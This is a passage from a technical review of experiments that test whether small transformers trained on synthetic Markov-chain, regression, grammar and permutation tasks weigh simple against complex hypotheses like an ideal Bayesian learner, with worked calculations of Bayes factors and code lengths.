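log p(X | s) ≈ log p(X | best-fitting chain of order s) − (V^s(V − 1)/2) log T

Deora and colleagues use this approximation, which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978, to explain why an ideal learner trained on two orders prefers the lower one when it suffices. With two symbols, the penalty is ½ log T for order 0 and log T for order 1. On balanced data both orders fit equally well, so order 0 leads by approximately ½ log₂ T bits, which is 2 bits at 16 transitions and 3 bits at 64.

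Real sequences are seldom perfectly balanced. If a fair coin generates the data, the best fit of order 1 will usually be slightly better, because its extra parameter picks up accidental patterns. By standard large-sample theory, the gain averages about half a natural-log unit, or 0.7 bits, for each extra parameter. At 16 transitions that nearly cancels the 0.86-bit lead, so a tester has to average over many sequences or calculate the reference for each one.

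### Where the approximation fails

The derivation drops every term that doesn't grow with T. In the balanced case this overstates order 0's lead by 1.1 bits at 16 transitions and by about 1.3 bits from 64 onwards. The error hardly matters at a thousand transitions, but at 16 it is larger than the true lead.

Deterministic patterns cause a different error. In the alternating sequence, the best-fitting probabilities are 0 and 1, at the edge of the allowed range, where the likelihood is not bell-shaped. Its width there shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T, so the correct penalty for each parameter is about twice what the formula gives, and the error grows with log T. Strelioff and colleagues make the related point that methods assuming a normal likelihood cannot handle sources in which some combinations of symbols never occur.

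The formula can be badly wrong when each history of preceding symbols occurs only a few times. Deora and colleagues compared orders 1 and 3 using three symbols and contexts of 300 symbols. Suppose a context of similar length has 324 transitions, in which each of the 27 possible three-symbol histories occurs twelve times and is followed by each symbol four times. Both orders then fit equally well. The formula puts order 1 ahead by 24 log₂ 324, or about 200 bits, but the exact lead is about 53 bits. The formula's penalty for each order-3 parameter assumes that all 324 transitions help estimate it, when only twelve do. A lead of 53 bits still makes order 1 practically certain, so the error doesn't change the qualitative prediction at this length. For much shorter contexts, only the exact calculation is safe.

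The exact Bayesian calculation can fail to find the right order when there is no upper limit on the orders considered. Csiszár and Shields (2000), in *The consistency of the BIC Markov order estimator*, proved that the approximate formula eventually chooses the right order without such a limit, but that the exact Bayesian estimator it is supposed to approximate fails to do so when the symbols are independent and uniformly random.

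A Markov chain of very high order can assign random data a higher probability than an order-0 model does, despite having vastly more parameters. Most of its contexts occur only once, and under a uniform prior a context never seen before gives each of two symbols a probability of one half. If no context recurs in sixteen transitions, the high-order class gives the data a probability of 1/65,536, while order 0 gives 1/218,790 for eight zeros and eight ones. The high-order chain does better because random coin flips happen to match what it predicts before it has learned anything. According to *On the minimal penalty for Markov order estimation* (2009), proofs that such estimators work require a cap on the order that grows like log T. Experiments with only two or three low orders avoid the problem.

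### When both classes fit perfectly

In linear regression, different weights can fit the examples perfectly and still give different predictions for a new input. In the version that Deora and colleagues analyse, each example consists of d numbers x₁ to x_d and a label y = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, without noise. The complex class draws all d weights from a standard normal distribution. The simple class draws only the first d/2 that way and sets the rest to zero. With at least d/2 examples but fewer than d, both classes can reproduce every label exactly. Only one set of weights in the simple class then fits the examples, while infinitely many in the complex class do. The complex class's average prediction is the one given by the fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares.

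The smallest case has d = 2 and one example, with input (1, 1) and label 1. A learner using the simple class infers the weights (1, 0), and one using the complex class infers (½, ½) on average. For a new input (1, 3), the first learner predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.

An ideal learner weighs the classes by the probability density each gives to the observed label. The label has a normal distribution with variance 1 under the simple class and variance 2 under the complex class, where two weights contribute. At a label of 1 the densities are 0.242 and 0.220, so with equal prior odds the simple class has a posterior probability of 52%. At a label of 3 it would have only 13%, because a large label is more likely with two weights than with one. At this point an ideal learner may therefore favour either class, depending on the size of the label, even though both fit perfectly.

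With d/2 + 1 examples, an ideal learner can tell for certain whether a task is simple or complex. When d = 10, for instance, the six labels of a simple task depend on only five weights, so they satisfy an exact linear equation. Labels from the complex class satisfy that equation with probability zero, so a learner that finds it holds becomes certain of the simple class. Deora and colleagues also conclude in favour of the simple class, which is right and even understated, but they do so by dividing two densities defined on spaces of different dimension. That ratio depends on the units of the labels, so it can't measure evidence.

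A little noise in the labels makes the change gradual. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the complex class leaves a label uncertain by about 1, the evidence grows by roughly 6 bits with each further example, which is much faster than the logarithmic rate.

Evidence for the simpler class also grows fast with discrete rules. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) compares two classes of functions on the numbers 0 to 15. A rotation adds the same number to every input, wrapping round after 15, and there are 16 of them. A bijection is any one-to-one assignment of outputs to inputs, and there are about 2 × 10¹³. The first input–output pair is equally probable under both classes. It fixes the rotation, but a random bijection could still send the second input to any of fifteen outputs. A second pair that fits the rotation therefore adds log₂ 15,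 or 3.9 bits, of evidence for rotations. The total rises to 7.7 bits after three pairs and 11.4 after four.

Here each input introduces something new to estimate under the complex class, which adds to that class's penalty. The log T rate applies only when a class has a fixed number of parameters and many observations bear on each one.

### Averaging over classes

An ideal learner averages over classes just as it averages over single hypotheses, and does not predict from the leading class alone:

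p(next | X) = Σ_s p(s | X) × p(next | X, s)

The four transitions in the sequence 01010 have marginal likelihood 1/30 under order 0 and 1/9 under order 1, so order 1 has a posterior probability of 10/13. Within each class, the predicted probability of a symbol is its count in the current context plus one, divided by that context's total count plus two. The probability that 1 comes next is therefore 3/6 under order 0 and 3/4 under order 1. The average of these, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two classes, is 9/13, or 69%.

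In the rotation example, two matching pairs give rotations a posterior probability of 15/16. The output that the rotation predicts for the next input has a probability of 94.2%, and the thirteen other unused outputs share the rest. A learner that simply selected rotations would give those thirteen a probability of zero, so its log loss would be infinite if one of them occurred. In the regression example, where training minimises squared error, the best single answer for the input (1, 3) is the posterior mean of about 1.48, which lies between the two classes' answers of 1 and 2.

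An ideal learner can be almost sure of the class and still be uncertain about its parameters. After sixteen alternating transitions, order 1 has a posterior probability of 99.96%, but the ideal probability that a 1 follows the final 0 is only 90%. The raw frequency is 100%, so a tester who used it as the standard would count a model's correct prediction of 90% as an error.

### What context length can reveal

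Varying the context length can separate an explicit simplicity prior from the automatic Occam penalty. The argument is a derivation from Bayes' theorem and not an experimental finding. In logarithms,

posterior log odds after T items = prior log odds + log Bayes factor after T items

The first term is the explicit prior, and the second contains the automatic penalty. For Markov chains, when the simple class is true, the second term eventually grows as ½ log T for each extra parameter in the complex class. On a plot of a learner's log odds for the simple class against log T, the explicit prior moves the whole curve up or down, and the automatic penalty gives it a slope.

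Strelioff and colleagues consider an explicit prior proportional to e to the power of minus the number of parameters, a penalty of 1.44 bits per extra parameter. For the balanced sequences, it raises order 0's lead from 0.86 to 2.30 bits at 16 transitions and from 1.72 to 3.17 bits at 64. They describe this as an offset that the evidence for a higher order must exceed before that order wins. In their own example, a first-order source in which 0 never follows 0, equal priors on orders 1 to 4 left some risk of choosing too high an order when there were fewer than about 100 symbols, and the penalty removed that risk.

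A tester can infer a model's log odds from its predictions, as Dalal and colleagues do for rotations. The same rearrangement works for Markov chains. If the next symbol has probability q₀ under order 0, q₁ under order 1 and q in the model's prediction, then the model's implied weight on order 1 is (q − q₀)/(q₁ − q₀).

Suppose that after 01010 a model gives 1 a probability of 61.4% instead of the ideal 69%. The implied weight on order 1 is (0.614 − 0.5)/0.25, or about 5/11, which corresponds to odds of 5 to 6. The exact Bayes factor is 10/3 in favour of order 1. Dividing the odds by this factor gives 1/4, so the model predicts as though order 0 had started out four times as probable as order 1. An explicit prior would describe the model's behaviour well if the same factor of four appeared at other context lengths, but less well if the factor changed with length.

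The method needs contexts in which the classes make different predictions. After a balanced sequence, both orders predict one half, so order 0's greater weight doesn't affect the next prediction. Very long contexts are also uninformative, because once one class has nearly all the weight, a tiny error in q produces a large error in the implied log odds.

Priors on parameters cause a harder problem. Jeffreys priors put less weight than uniform priors on probabilities near one half and more on those near 0 and 1. Switching from uniform to Jeffreys priors adds about 0.65 bits to order 0's lead on long balanced sequences, because order 1 has two parameters near one half and order 0 has only one. The shift is nearly constant, so it looks just like a class prior that favours order 0 by 1.57 to 1. Parameter priors matter even within one class. Feder and Urbanke calculate that for a coin whose bias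 is either 0.2 or 0.8, a Bayesian predictor that knows this has a total log loss about 2.3 bits lower over 256 predictions than one that assumes a uniform prior.

An experimenter who trains small transformers on artificial tasks sets both kinds of prior and can calculate the whole curve in advance. Neither prior is known for a pretrained model, so a constant offset could come from either. For pretrained models, the slope is therefore better evidence of an automatic penalty than the offset is of an explicit prior.

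## Testing small transformers trained on known tasks

Networks trained from scratch on artificial sequences give the cleanest test, because the experimenter knows the prior and can calculate the ideal prediction. If each training sequence also comes from freshly drawn parameters, the network can't predict a test sequence from memory, because that sequence has its own parameters. Results from a network trained on only two or three kinds of task can show what transformers are able to learn, but they are much weaker evidence of what a language model does with ordinary text.

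### Markov chains of two orders

In their Markov-chain experiments, Deora and colleagues trained GPT-2-type transformers on chains over three symbols. One network trained on chains of orders 1 and 3, with 300 symbols in each sequence, and another on orders 1 and 2, with 200. The researchers then tested the networks on contexts from new chains and recorded the probabilities each network gave to the next symbol.

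They compared these probabilities with frequencies counted in the context. Bigram statistics record how often each symbol followed the current one, so they suit an order-1 chain. Trigram statistics do the same for the last two symbols and tetragram statistics for the last three, which suits orders 2 and 3. The distance between a set of frequencies P and a prediction Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

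KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

It is zero when P and Q are identical. With logarithms to base 2, it gives the average number of extra bits needed to encode symbols drawn from P using a code designed for Q.

After enough training, the predictions of the network trained on orders 1 and 3 were closest to bigram statistics on order-1 contexts and to tetragram statistics on order-3 contexts. The network trained on orders 1 and 2 switched between bigram and trigram statistics in the same way. The order-1 contexts test whether a network prefers the simpler hypothesis, since it could have applied tetragram statistics to everything. Using tetragrams on an order-3 chain shows only that a network can use a long history.

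Deora and colleagues also varied the context length, using a network trained on orders 1 and 3 with 400 symbols per sequence. On order-1 contexts, the network's predictions stayed close to bigram statistics at every length. They were far from tetragram statistics in short contexts and moved closer as the contexts grew. Deora and colleagues read the wide gap at short lengths as further evidence of a preference for the simpler explanation. The constant closeness to bigram statistics is better evidence, because some of the gap comes from comparing the network with raw tetragram frequencies. In a context of 50 symbols, each of the 27 possible three-symbol histories has occurred fewer than twice on average, so these frequencies are often 0% or 100%. An ideal order-3 learner smooths its counts, so it would also be far from them.

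### Regression and grammars

The regression experiments equally mixed the two classes described earlier (all d weights active, or only the first d/2), with d = 10 or d = 20 and 39 examples in each training sequence. The test compared the network's answer for a new input with two least-squares solutions, one fitted using all d input coordinates and the other using only the first d/2.

The informative range is again from d/2 examples to just below d, where both solutions fit a simple task perfectly. Over 2,000 contexts, the networks' answers to simple tasks in this range were much closer to the half-size solution. On complex tasks, they followed the full-size solution. An ideal learner does the same from d/2 + 1 examples onwards.

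The design made the simple class easy to find. The zeros were always in the same half, so the network did not have to work out which 10 of 20 weights were active from 184,756 possibilities. Training also followed a curriculum that started with easier tasks, using d/4 active weights and adding more in stages. Deora and colleagues therefore repeated the d = 20 experiment without the curriculum. The network still learned the half-size solution, but took much longer.

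The third testbed was a pair of nested probabilistic grammars, which are sets of rules that generate strings at random. The complex grammar builds strings from the pairs ab, ba, aa and bb, and each sequence has its own probabilities for the four pairs. The simple grammar allows only ab and ba. At test time the network received a series of single pairs, separated by end markers, and then the first letter of one more pair. The simple grammar allows only b after an initial a, while the complex grammar also allows a second a.

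The network's predictions closely matched the simple grammar on simple contexts and were closer to the complex grammar on complex ones. It was trained on contexts of 50 symbols, enough for about sixteen pairs, and performed worse when test contexts were very short. An ideal learner would also be less sure on short contexts. If n pairs have all been ab or ba, the marginal likelihoods favour the simple grammar by a factor of (n + 2)(n + 3)/6, which is 57 after sixteen pairs but only 5 after three. A tester needs this factor to tell whether poor performance comes from the network or from a lack of evidence in the context.

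### Networks that never met a simple task

The paper's most informative experiment is a control in which networks were trained only on higher-order chains, either order 3 alone or order 2 alone. These networks had the same design and training method as the ones that switched, but they kept using higher-order statistics on order-1 contexts. Likewise, a regression network trained only on tasks with all ten weights stayed closest to the full-size solution, even on contexts in which five weights were zero.

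The networks preferred simpler hypotheses only when their training mixture included simple tasks. Without those tasks, they behaved like an ideal learner with only the complex class available.

Tests on orders outside the training mixture support the same conclusion. Deora and colleagues gave order-2 and order-4 contexts to a network trained on orders 1 and 3. If the network generally used the lowest sufficient order, it would have used trigram statistics on order-2 contexts and statistics over the four preceding symbols on order-4 contexts. On order-4 contexts, it instead used tetragram statistics, the highest-order statistics it had learned.

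On order-2 contexts, the transformer's predictions did not follow bigram statistics but were almost equally close to trigram and tetragram statistics. At 300 symbols, the relative gap between the closest and second-closest statistics was 0.11, compared with 1.62 for order-1 contexts and 1.07 for order-3 contexts. Deora and colleagues describe this as a failure to commit to either explanation. But an ideal learner restricted to orders 1 and 3 might produce a similar result. It would normally choose order 3, because order 1 can't describe the data, and then smooth the counts. For example, if a three-symbol history has occurred eleven times, followed by the three symbols 7, 3 and 1 times, the raw tetragram frequencies are 64%, 27% and 9%, while the ideal order-3 prediction is 57%, 29% and 14%. If the trigram frequencies, which rest on about three times as much data, happen to be 55%, 30% and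 15%, the ideal order-3 prediction is closer to them than to the tetragram frequencies. Deora and colleagues compared their networks with raw frequencies rather than the exact Bayesian mixture, so their results can't distinguish indecision from smoothing.

### Training mixture, size and LSTMs

Deora and colleagues varied the share of order-1 sequences in training from 10% to 90%. Networks learned to use bigram statistics on order-1 contexts even when these sequences were rare. As the share rose, the networks took longer to learn tetragram statistics, and at the highest shares they tended to use bigrams on order-3 contexts too. Training on 64 sequences per step instead of 32 reduced the problem.

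An ideal learner would hardly change with this training mix, so the result may not reflect the stronger preference for simplicity that it appears to show. A 90% share of order-1 sequences gives prior odds of 9 to 1, or 3.2 bits, while a typical order-3 context of 300 symbols supplies tens of bits of evidence for order 3. Larger training steps helped, which also suggests that these networks had learned too little from the rarer sequences and were not weighing them against a strong prior.

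Network size had a similar effect. A six-layer network that represented each symbol with 30 numbers (an embedding dimension of 30) learned bigram statistics but never tetragram statistics. Every wider network that Deora and colleagues tried learned both, and the widest learned them fastest. A tester who gave the narrow network only order-1 contexts would have mistaken its inability to use tetragram statistics for a preference for the simpler explanation.

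They also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. LSTMs could also select the right order, but needed considerably more capacity than transformers to do so reliably. Attention, which lets a transformer use information from earlier positions, therefore seems to make the task easier without being necessary for it.

### Exact posteriors in "wind tunnels"

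Raw frequencies show which class a network favours, but they are a crude test of whether it favours that class as strongly as it should. Dalal and colleagues (July 2026) built tasks small enough to calculate the exact posterior at every step, and called them wind tunnels. For each training sequence, the generator picks one of two classes with equal probability, picks a function from that class, and lists input–output pairs. In one task, the example used earlier, the two classes are rotations and all bijections on the numbers 0 to 15.

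Their main task replaces rotations with involutions, functions that sort the sixteen numbers into eight couples and map each number to its partner. Applying an involution twice therefore returns the original number. There are about 2 million involutions, far fewer than there are bijections. After k pairs that fit an involution,

P(D | involutions) = (r − 1)!! / 15!!

P(D | bijections) = (16 − k)! / 16!

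where r is the number of elements that still have no known partner, and the double factorial 15!! means 15 × 13 × 11 × … × 1.

The evidence for an involution increases sharply when a pair reverses an earlier one. Two pairs with unrelated inputs, say 3 → 9 and 7 → 2, favour involutions by a factor of only 1.23. If the third pair is 9 → 3, the factor rises to 17, because an involution had to map 9 to 3, while a random bijection could have mapped it to any of fourteen unused outputs. After one more unrelated pair and a second reversed pair, the factor is 244 and the posterior probability of the involution class is 99.6%.

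Dalal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.8 million parameters and compared the entropy of its predictions (their uncertainty in bits) with that of an ideal learner. They also compared the class posterior, which is implied by the probability the transformer gave to the output that the structured class predicts. The second comparison is needed because a network could be as confident as the ideal learner while favouring the wrong output. On involutions, the average error was 0.011 bits in entropy and 0.004 in the class posterior, which runs from 0 to 1. This is a much closer match than any ranking of n-gram statistics could establish.

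They repeated the tasks with arbitrary symbols whose meanings changed from one sequence to the next. The average entropy errors, in bits, were as follows:

| Task | Number labels | Labels reshuffled for each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Involutions against bijections | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Involutions against 3-cycles | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Rotations against bijections | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplications against bijections | 0.03 | 1.17 |
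| Affine maps against bijections | 1.11 | – |

A 3-cycle function groups the numbers into triples and moves each number one place round its triple. No function is both an involution and a 3-cycle function, and one well-chosen pair is enough to tell them apart. The small error on this task shows that a network can recognise a class that isn't nested in the competing class. It is weaker evidence about a complexity penalty, because the decisive pair rules out one class altogether.

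The failures in the table matter more for the question of simplicity. Relabelling the symbols doesn't affect an ideal learner if it can work out the new order of the labels, and in the rotation task a header in each sequence gave that order. Yet the networks with reshuffled labels behaved as though every function were an arbitrary bijection. They learned to rule out outputs that had already occurred, which suits the complex class, but gave rotations almost none of the weight they should have. Increasing the network to 316 million parameters lowered the error only from 1.28 to 1.17 bits. When arbitrary labels kept the same meaning in every sequence, the error was only 0.009 bits.

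The networks failed on affine maps, which multiply the input by one number and add another, even with ordinary number labels. Dalal and colleagues used 17 numbers, which allow 272 such maps. Any two pairs fix the map, and two more pairs that agree with it should favour affine maps over the bijections by 15 × 14, or 210 to 1. The trained networks applied almost no such penalty to the bijections, and a network nine times larger did no better. Dalal and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic needed to check an affine map, which includes division. They leave open whether a different training schedule would succeed. Starting with mostly simple tasks had sped up learning on rotations about fivefold, but they did not try this with affine maps.

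A complexity penalty therefore depends on more than the sizes of the classes. It appears only if the network can detect that the context fits the simple class. The result also depends on when the network is tested. Without the easier start, a network on the rotation task used only the bijection class for 80,000 training steps and then abruptly began to favour rotations where appropriate, so a test at step 70,000 would have found no preference.

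All these tasks gave the two classes equal probability in the final training mixture, so they provide little evidence about how a network handles an explicit prior. In the involution task, revealing inputs came at regular intervals, and Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a random order would be needed to rule out a strategy based on position. They also gave the task as text to five pretrained language models. Those models' implied class posteriors moved in the right direction, but even the best model, GPT-4o, was off by 0.18 on average. These figures are rough because they rest on partial probabilities or small samples.

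### What happens inside, and in other architectures

The evidence from inside the wind-tunnel networks comes from a failed case, a 25-million-parameter network trained on rotations with reshuffled labels. Its later positions gave 35.8% of their attention to the header, close to the 36.0% that evenly spread attention would give. Replacing the header with a wrong one, or deleting it, did not change the error. So the network had never learned to use the information in the header that would have revealed a rotation.

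A separate network learned to translate labels into numbers with 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps, so reading the header was not itself the obstacle. When the task combined translation with addition, another network reached only 18.6% accuracy after 150,000 steps; guessing would give 6.25%.

Dalal and colleagues suggest that an attention head in the successful involution network searches the earlier outputs for the current input and copies the number paired with it, but they did not examine the network for such a head. Deora and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for a two-layer transformer to compute bigram frequencies, which it could use to start weighing orders, but the proof doesn't show that training finds those weights. Neither paper has located a place in a successful network where two classes compete.

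Dalal and colleagues tested only transformers, but Deora and colleagues report results for LSTMs, and Feder and Urbanke cite two findings on other designs. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on sources with randomly drawn memory structures, and both matched the loss of the ideal mixture. Bondaschi and colleagues showed that a single-layer Mamba, a more recent recurrent design, can apply the ideal add-one smoothing to Markov chains. The Mamba result concerns estimation within a class rather than a choice between classes, but together these findings make it unlikely that ideal behaviour of this kind requires attention.

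### Discovering structure that the symbols hide

In the experiments so far, the simple class was always one of a few fixed alternatives. Feder and Urbanke (October 2026) studied sources in which the network has to discover a new simplifying structure for each sequence. In their hardest case, every symbol stands for a pair of values, one with 2 possibilities and the other with 8, and the two values follow independent order-1 chains. Each sequence has its own table assigning the 16 pairs to 16 labels, and the network receives only the labels.

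A learner could treat the labels as an ordinary order-1 chain, with 16 × 15 = 240 free parameters. The two hidden chains need only 2 × 1 + 8 × 7 = 58, but the learner must then work out which of 259,459,200 essentially different tables applies, and specifying one takes 27.95 bits. Over 1,024 predictions, an ideal learner's total loss is 27.5 bits higher without the table than with it. Not knowing the table therefore lengthens the prequential code by almost exactly the number of bits that a two-part code would use to write the table down.

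Feder and Urbanke measured how many more bits each predictor lost on the next symbol than a predictor that had the true probabilities. After 1,024 symbols, the ideal learner lost 0.038 bits, and a Bayesian learner that ignored the hidden pairs, and so used the more complex class, lost 0.124. Transformers with two layers came close to this second learner, losing 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two training runs. Transformers with eight layers and four times as many training sequences lost only 0.040 bits in both runs. Since the two groups of transformers differed in size, amount of training and training schedule, the comparison doesn't show which change mattered most.

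The result for the two-layer networks is a mirror image of the control by Deora and colleagues. The networks trained only on sequences with the simple hidden structure, yet they performed about as well as a learner that ignored it. Similar losses don't prove that the networks used the same method as that learner, but training only on simple sources was evidently not enough to make a small network exploit their simplicity.

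In another experiment, each training sequence came from one of three families of chains over 64 symbols, with no label identifying the family. One family had the paired structure with a known table. In another, the same few symbols were likely in every row of transition probabilities, and in the third, the rows had no common set of likely symbols. In two runs, four-layer transformers were within 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits of the exact Bayesian average over the three families after four symbols. Four symbols are too few to identify the family, so this tests averaging over families as well as the final choice between them.

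Matching the ideal learner on ordinary test sequences doesn't show how a network behaves on other sequences, so Feder and Urbanke used the ideal learner to predict how trained networks would behave in unusual conditions. They took a network trained on paired symbols with a known table and shuffled the labels, so that the two values no longer followed independent chains. They calculated that a learner assuming independent chains would keep losing 2.237 bits per symbol however long the context. After 1,024 symbols, the network was losing 2.309 bits per symbol and the ideal learner was losing 2.299 on the same sequences. Like the networks trained only on order-3 chains, this one kept using the structure of its training family when the context no longer fit it.

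Another test examined predictions at the first appearance of a symbol, when the context doesn't yet show what tends to follow it. If the rows share favourites, transitions from other symbols still help predict what comes next. At one setting of this family, after 64 symbols, the ideal learner used those transitions to save 0.799 bits over a uniform guess, and the transformer saved 0.793. Networks trained on rows without common favourites saved less than 0.0005 bits. The information a network carried over from one part of the context to another depended on the relations in its training sequences.

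Feder and Urbanke note that agreement in loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior. Their sources are also synthetic, and their largest network has 26 million parameters. Even so, a network is less likely to pass the tests under unusual conditions by accident than to produce a single match on a learning curve.

### How such a test can mislead

Very long contexts make the difference between simple and complex hypotheses hard to measure. On an order-1 chain, bigram and tetragram frequencies differ only through sampling noise. With three symbols, a standard large-sample estimate puts their divergence at about 0.1 bits for a context of 300 symbols and 0.001 bits for one of 30,000. At the longer length, a network that always used tetragrams would match the bigram frequencies nearly as well as one that had selected order 1. The regression test cannot distinguish the two solutions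 once the number of examples reaches d, because they become identical.

Comparing a network with only one statistic causes similar errors. A small distance from bigram statistics on order-1 contexts means little without the distance from tetragram statistics. Even both distances don't show that the network chooses between the two unless it also uses tetragrams when the context requires them, which the network with an embedding dimension of 30 does not do. Adding more statistics still doesn't replace a comparison with the exact mixture, because the closest statistic may describe the network's behaviour poorly.

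For the small networks, the controls on complex-only training favour the view that the preference for simpler hypotheses reflects the training mixture rather than a general bias of transformers. A network that imitates the ideal learner inherits that learner's automatic Occam penalty. Deora and colleagues suggest that the preference may be inherent to transformers trained on diverse tasks, and offer an experiment with GPT-4 in support. Feder and Urbanke discuss the same finding and say that, in their own setting, such a preference comes from the prior, not the architecture.

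A bias in the architecture should make networks depart from the exact reference in a consistent direction, but the networks in these experiments erred in both directions. Networks that were too narrow, or were trained on too few order-3 sequences, erred towards the simple class by using bigrams where they should have used tetragrams. Other networks erred towards the complex class. Those given reshuffled rotations or affine maps treated them as arbitrary bijections, and the two-layer networks did no better than a learner that missed the hidden pairs. Plausibly, an undertrained or undersized network uses whatever statistic is easiest for it to learn to compute, and that statistic belongs to the simpler hypothesis in some tasks and the more complex one in others.

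## Finding what in training produces the preference

The small transformers preferred simple hypotheses only when their training mixture contained simple tasks. But the training objective, learning process and architecture also affect what a model learns from a mixture, and researchers have proposed each of them as a separate source of simplicity. To show that one of them matters, an experimenter has to change it, hold the rest fixed, and check whether the preference changes. Much of the evidence does not come from experiments like this. Much of it also concerns the function a network learns during training, which may not affect how it weighs hypotheses in a prompt.

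### The training objective

Sequence models train on next-token loss, which sums −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each item in a training sequence. This sum is the prequential code length L_preq(D), with the model itself as the learner. To make the match exact, Elmoznino and colleagues treat the network's trained weights as defining a learning procedure T. As the network reads a context, its activations encode a predictor that T has in effect fitted to the items so far. Each new item updates the predictor, while the weights stay fixed.

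The total equals the bits that the final predictor would need for the whole sequence (its training error) plus the regret, which is where complexity adds to the cost. The two sequences of sixteen transitions used earlier show the trade-off. For ideal learners that each use a single class of Markov chain, the bits divide as follows:

| Sequence | Class | Training error | Regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
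| Balanced | Order 0 | 16.0 | 1.7 | 17.7 |
| Balanced | Order 1 | 16.0 | 2.6 | 18.6 |
| Alternating | Order 0 | 16.0 | 1.7 | 17.7 |
| Alternating | Order 1 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6.3 |

On the balanced sequence, both classes end with the same error, and order 1 does worse because its regret is larger. On the alternating sequence, order 1 has 2.2 bits more regret but 13.6 bits less error.

Elmoznino and colleagues also relate the loss to Kolmogorov complexity. Someone who has T and the code can decode the sequence D, then apply T to it and obtain the final predictor p. Together, T and the code therefore describe both D and p, so up to a constant

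K(D, p) ≤ L_preq(D) + K(T)

By a standard theorem, K(D, p) equals K(p) + K(D | p) apart from a logarithmic term. If D is typical of the data that p predicts, K(D | p) is about −log₂ p(D), which is the training error. So, approximately,

K(p) − log₂ p(D) ≤ L_preq(D) + K(T)

Reducing the loss thus lowers a ceiling on the training error plus the complexity of the predictor that the model inferred from its context.

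The weak point is K(T), the complexity of the trained network. A network that had memorised D could encode it in almost no bits, because the complexity would be in T instead. Elmoznino and colleagues answer that a network trained on many datasets can't memorise them all. Training on many datasets also spreads K(T) over them, but the upper bound may still be high. Listing a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits, or 1,600 bits for each of 10,000 datasets, which is more than many short contexts contain. The weights may compress well below that, but until someone shows how far, we can conclude little from the bound about a single short prompt.

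The derivation also does not determine which predictors count as simple. Regret measures how fast a particular learner adapts, which depends on how that learner was trained. For a known mixture, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the ideal Bayesian learner whose prior is the mixture. Training on next-token loss therefore favours whichever hypotheses are common in the mixture, even if they are complex.

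### Changing the objective and little else

Elmoznino and colleagues trained two versions of the same transformer on input-label pairs to isolate the effect of the training objective. One version predicted the label of a new input, as usual. The other predicted the label of an input already in the context, so training rewarded it only for fitting examples it had seen, not for generalising. Both versions compressed the context into a vector of 128 numbers, and a separate small network answered from that vector, to prevent the second version from simply looking up the answer.

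The tasks were noisy linear functions of three inputs, sums of three sine waves, and a version of the game Mastermind. In Mastermind, the context lists random guesses at an eight-digit code. Each guess comes with two scores, the number of digits with the right value in the right position and the number with the right value in any position. The network has to predict both scores for a new guess. For each kind of task, the networks were trained on 10,000 functions and tested on 100 new ones.

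The usual version predicted new labels better than the other version when contexts were short, and equally well when they were long. On harder tasks, its advantage lasted to longer contexts. The gap also grew when the sine-wave task had more input dimensions.

In a further experiment, the researchers could see the complexity directly because the networks had to output the coefficients of a polynomial. The true functions were noisy straight lines or cubics, but the polynomial's degree could be much higher. Given 15 points, the networks trained on old examples used high-degree terms to follow the noise, while the networks trained on new examples kept those terms small.

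The objective clearly matters here, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the mixture of training functions. These functions all had low degree, so a network trained to predict new labels could reduce its loss by learning that high-degree terms are absent. The other version was trained on the same functions but didn't benefit from learning this, because following the noise reduced its loss. The usual objective made the network adopt the mixture as its prior. If all the training functions had been of degree ten, that objective would presumably have produced a prior that includes high-degree terms.

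Elmoznino and colleagues also trained networks with the loss counted only on the second half of each sequence. The data came from hidden Markov models, in which unseen states drive the visible symbols. These networks predicted worse from short contexts, but beyond 100 symbols the difference was not statistically significant. Networks that were not trained to predict from short contexts should do worse on them whether or not they prefer simple hypotheses, so this result is weak evidence about a preference for simplicity.

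An objective that rewards good compression doesn't guarantee it. Elmoznino and colleagues compared their transformers with ordinary networks trained from scratch by gradient descent on the examples of a single task. The transformers predicted better when there were few examples, but with many examples the ordinary networks caught up, and on Mastermind they did better. The transformers had underfitted, meaning they failed to use structure in the data. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that a transformer fits its context in one pass through a fixed number of layers, while gradient descent can run for any number of steps. As with the narrow network that never learned tetragram statistics, a tester could mistake this limit for a complexity penalty.

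Architecture affected the results too. A transformer without the 128-number bottleneck was the only model that did well on Mastermind, but two versions of Mamba did better than it on the hidden Markov models.

They also gave Mastermind to GPT-4o, with the rules explained in the prompt. It predicted the scores worse than a baseline that used only the frequency of each score in the context, and far worse than a small transformer trained on the game. The prompt told GPT-4o to reply with only two digits, so it couldn't write out its reasoning first, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The result still illustrates a limit of the theory, which is that minimising average code length over the training data does not guarantee good predictions on a new kind of task.

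### Writing simplicity into the data

If the mixture supplies the prior, training a network on the outputs of random programs should give it something like Solomonoff's prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors*. If a universal machine reads coin flips as its program, any particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^−ℓ. With the invented lengths used for "2, 4, 8", the 10-bit program for doubling would appear 64 times as often as the 16-bit quadratic, so the training data favour simple programs through frequency alone.

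Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the statistics of such data converge to Solomonoff's prior as the limits on program length, running time and output length grow. A network with enough capacity, trained successfully on enough of the data, would therefore become a Solomonoff predictor. In practice they had to keep the limits small. Each program ran for 1,000 steps on BrainPhoque, their seven-instruction machine, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. They trained transformers, LSTMs and three other recurrent designs, each in three sizes.

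Larger networks predicted the outputs of new programs better, and all the networks had a higher loss when the generating program was longer. This fits a simplicity prior but doesn't prove one, because longer programs tend to leave more to learn, so even a predictor without such a prior might do worse on them. Comparing the networks with an exact Solomonoff predictor would settle the question, but its predictions are uncomputable. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper bound on its loss, the number of bits needed to write the generating program after removing its redundant instructions. Every network's loss was below this bound, which they describe as rather loose.

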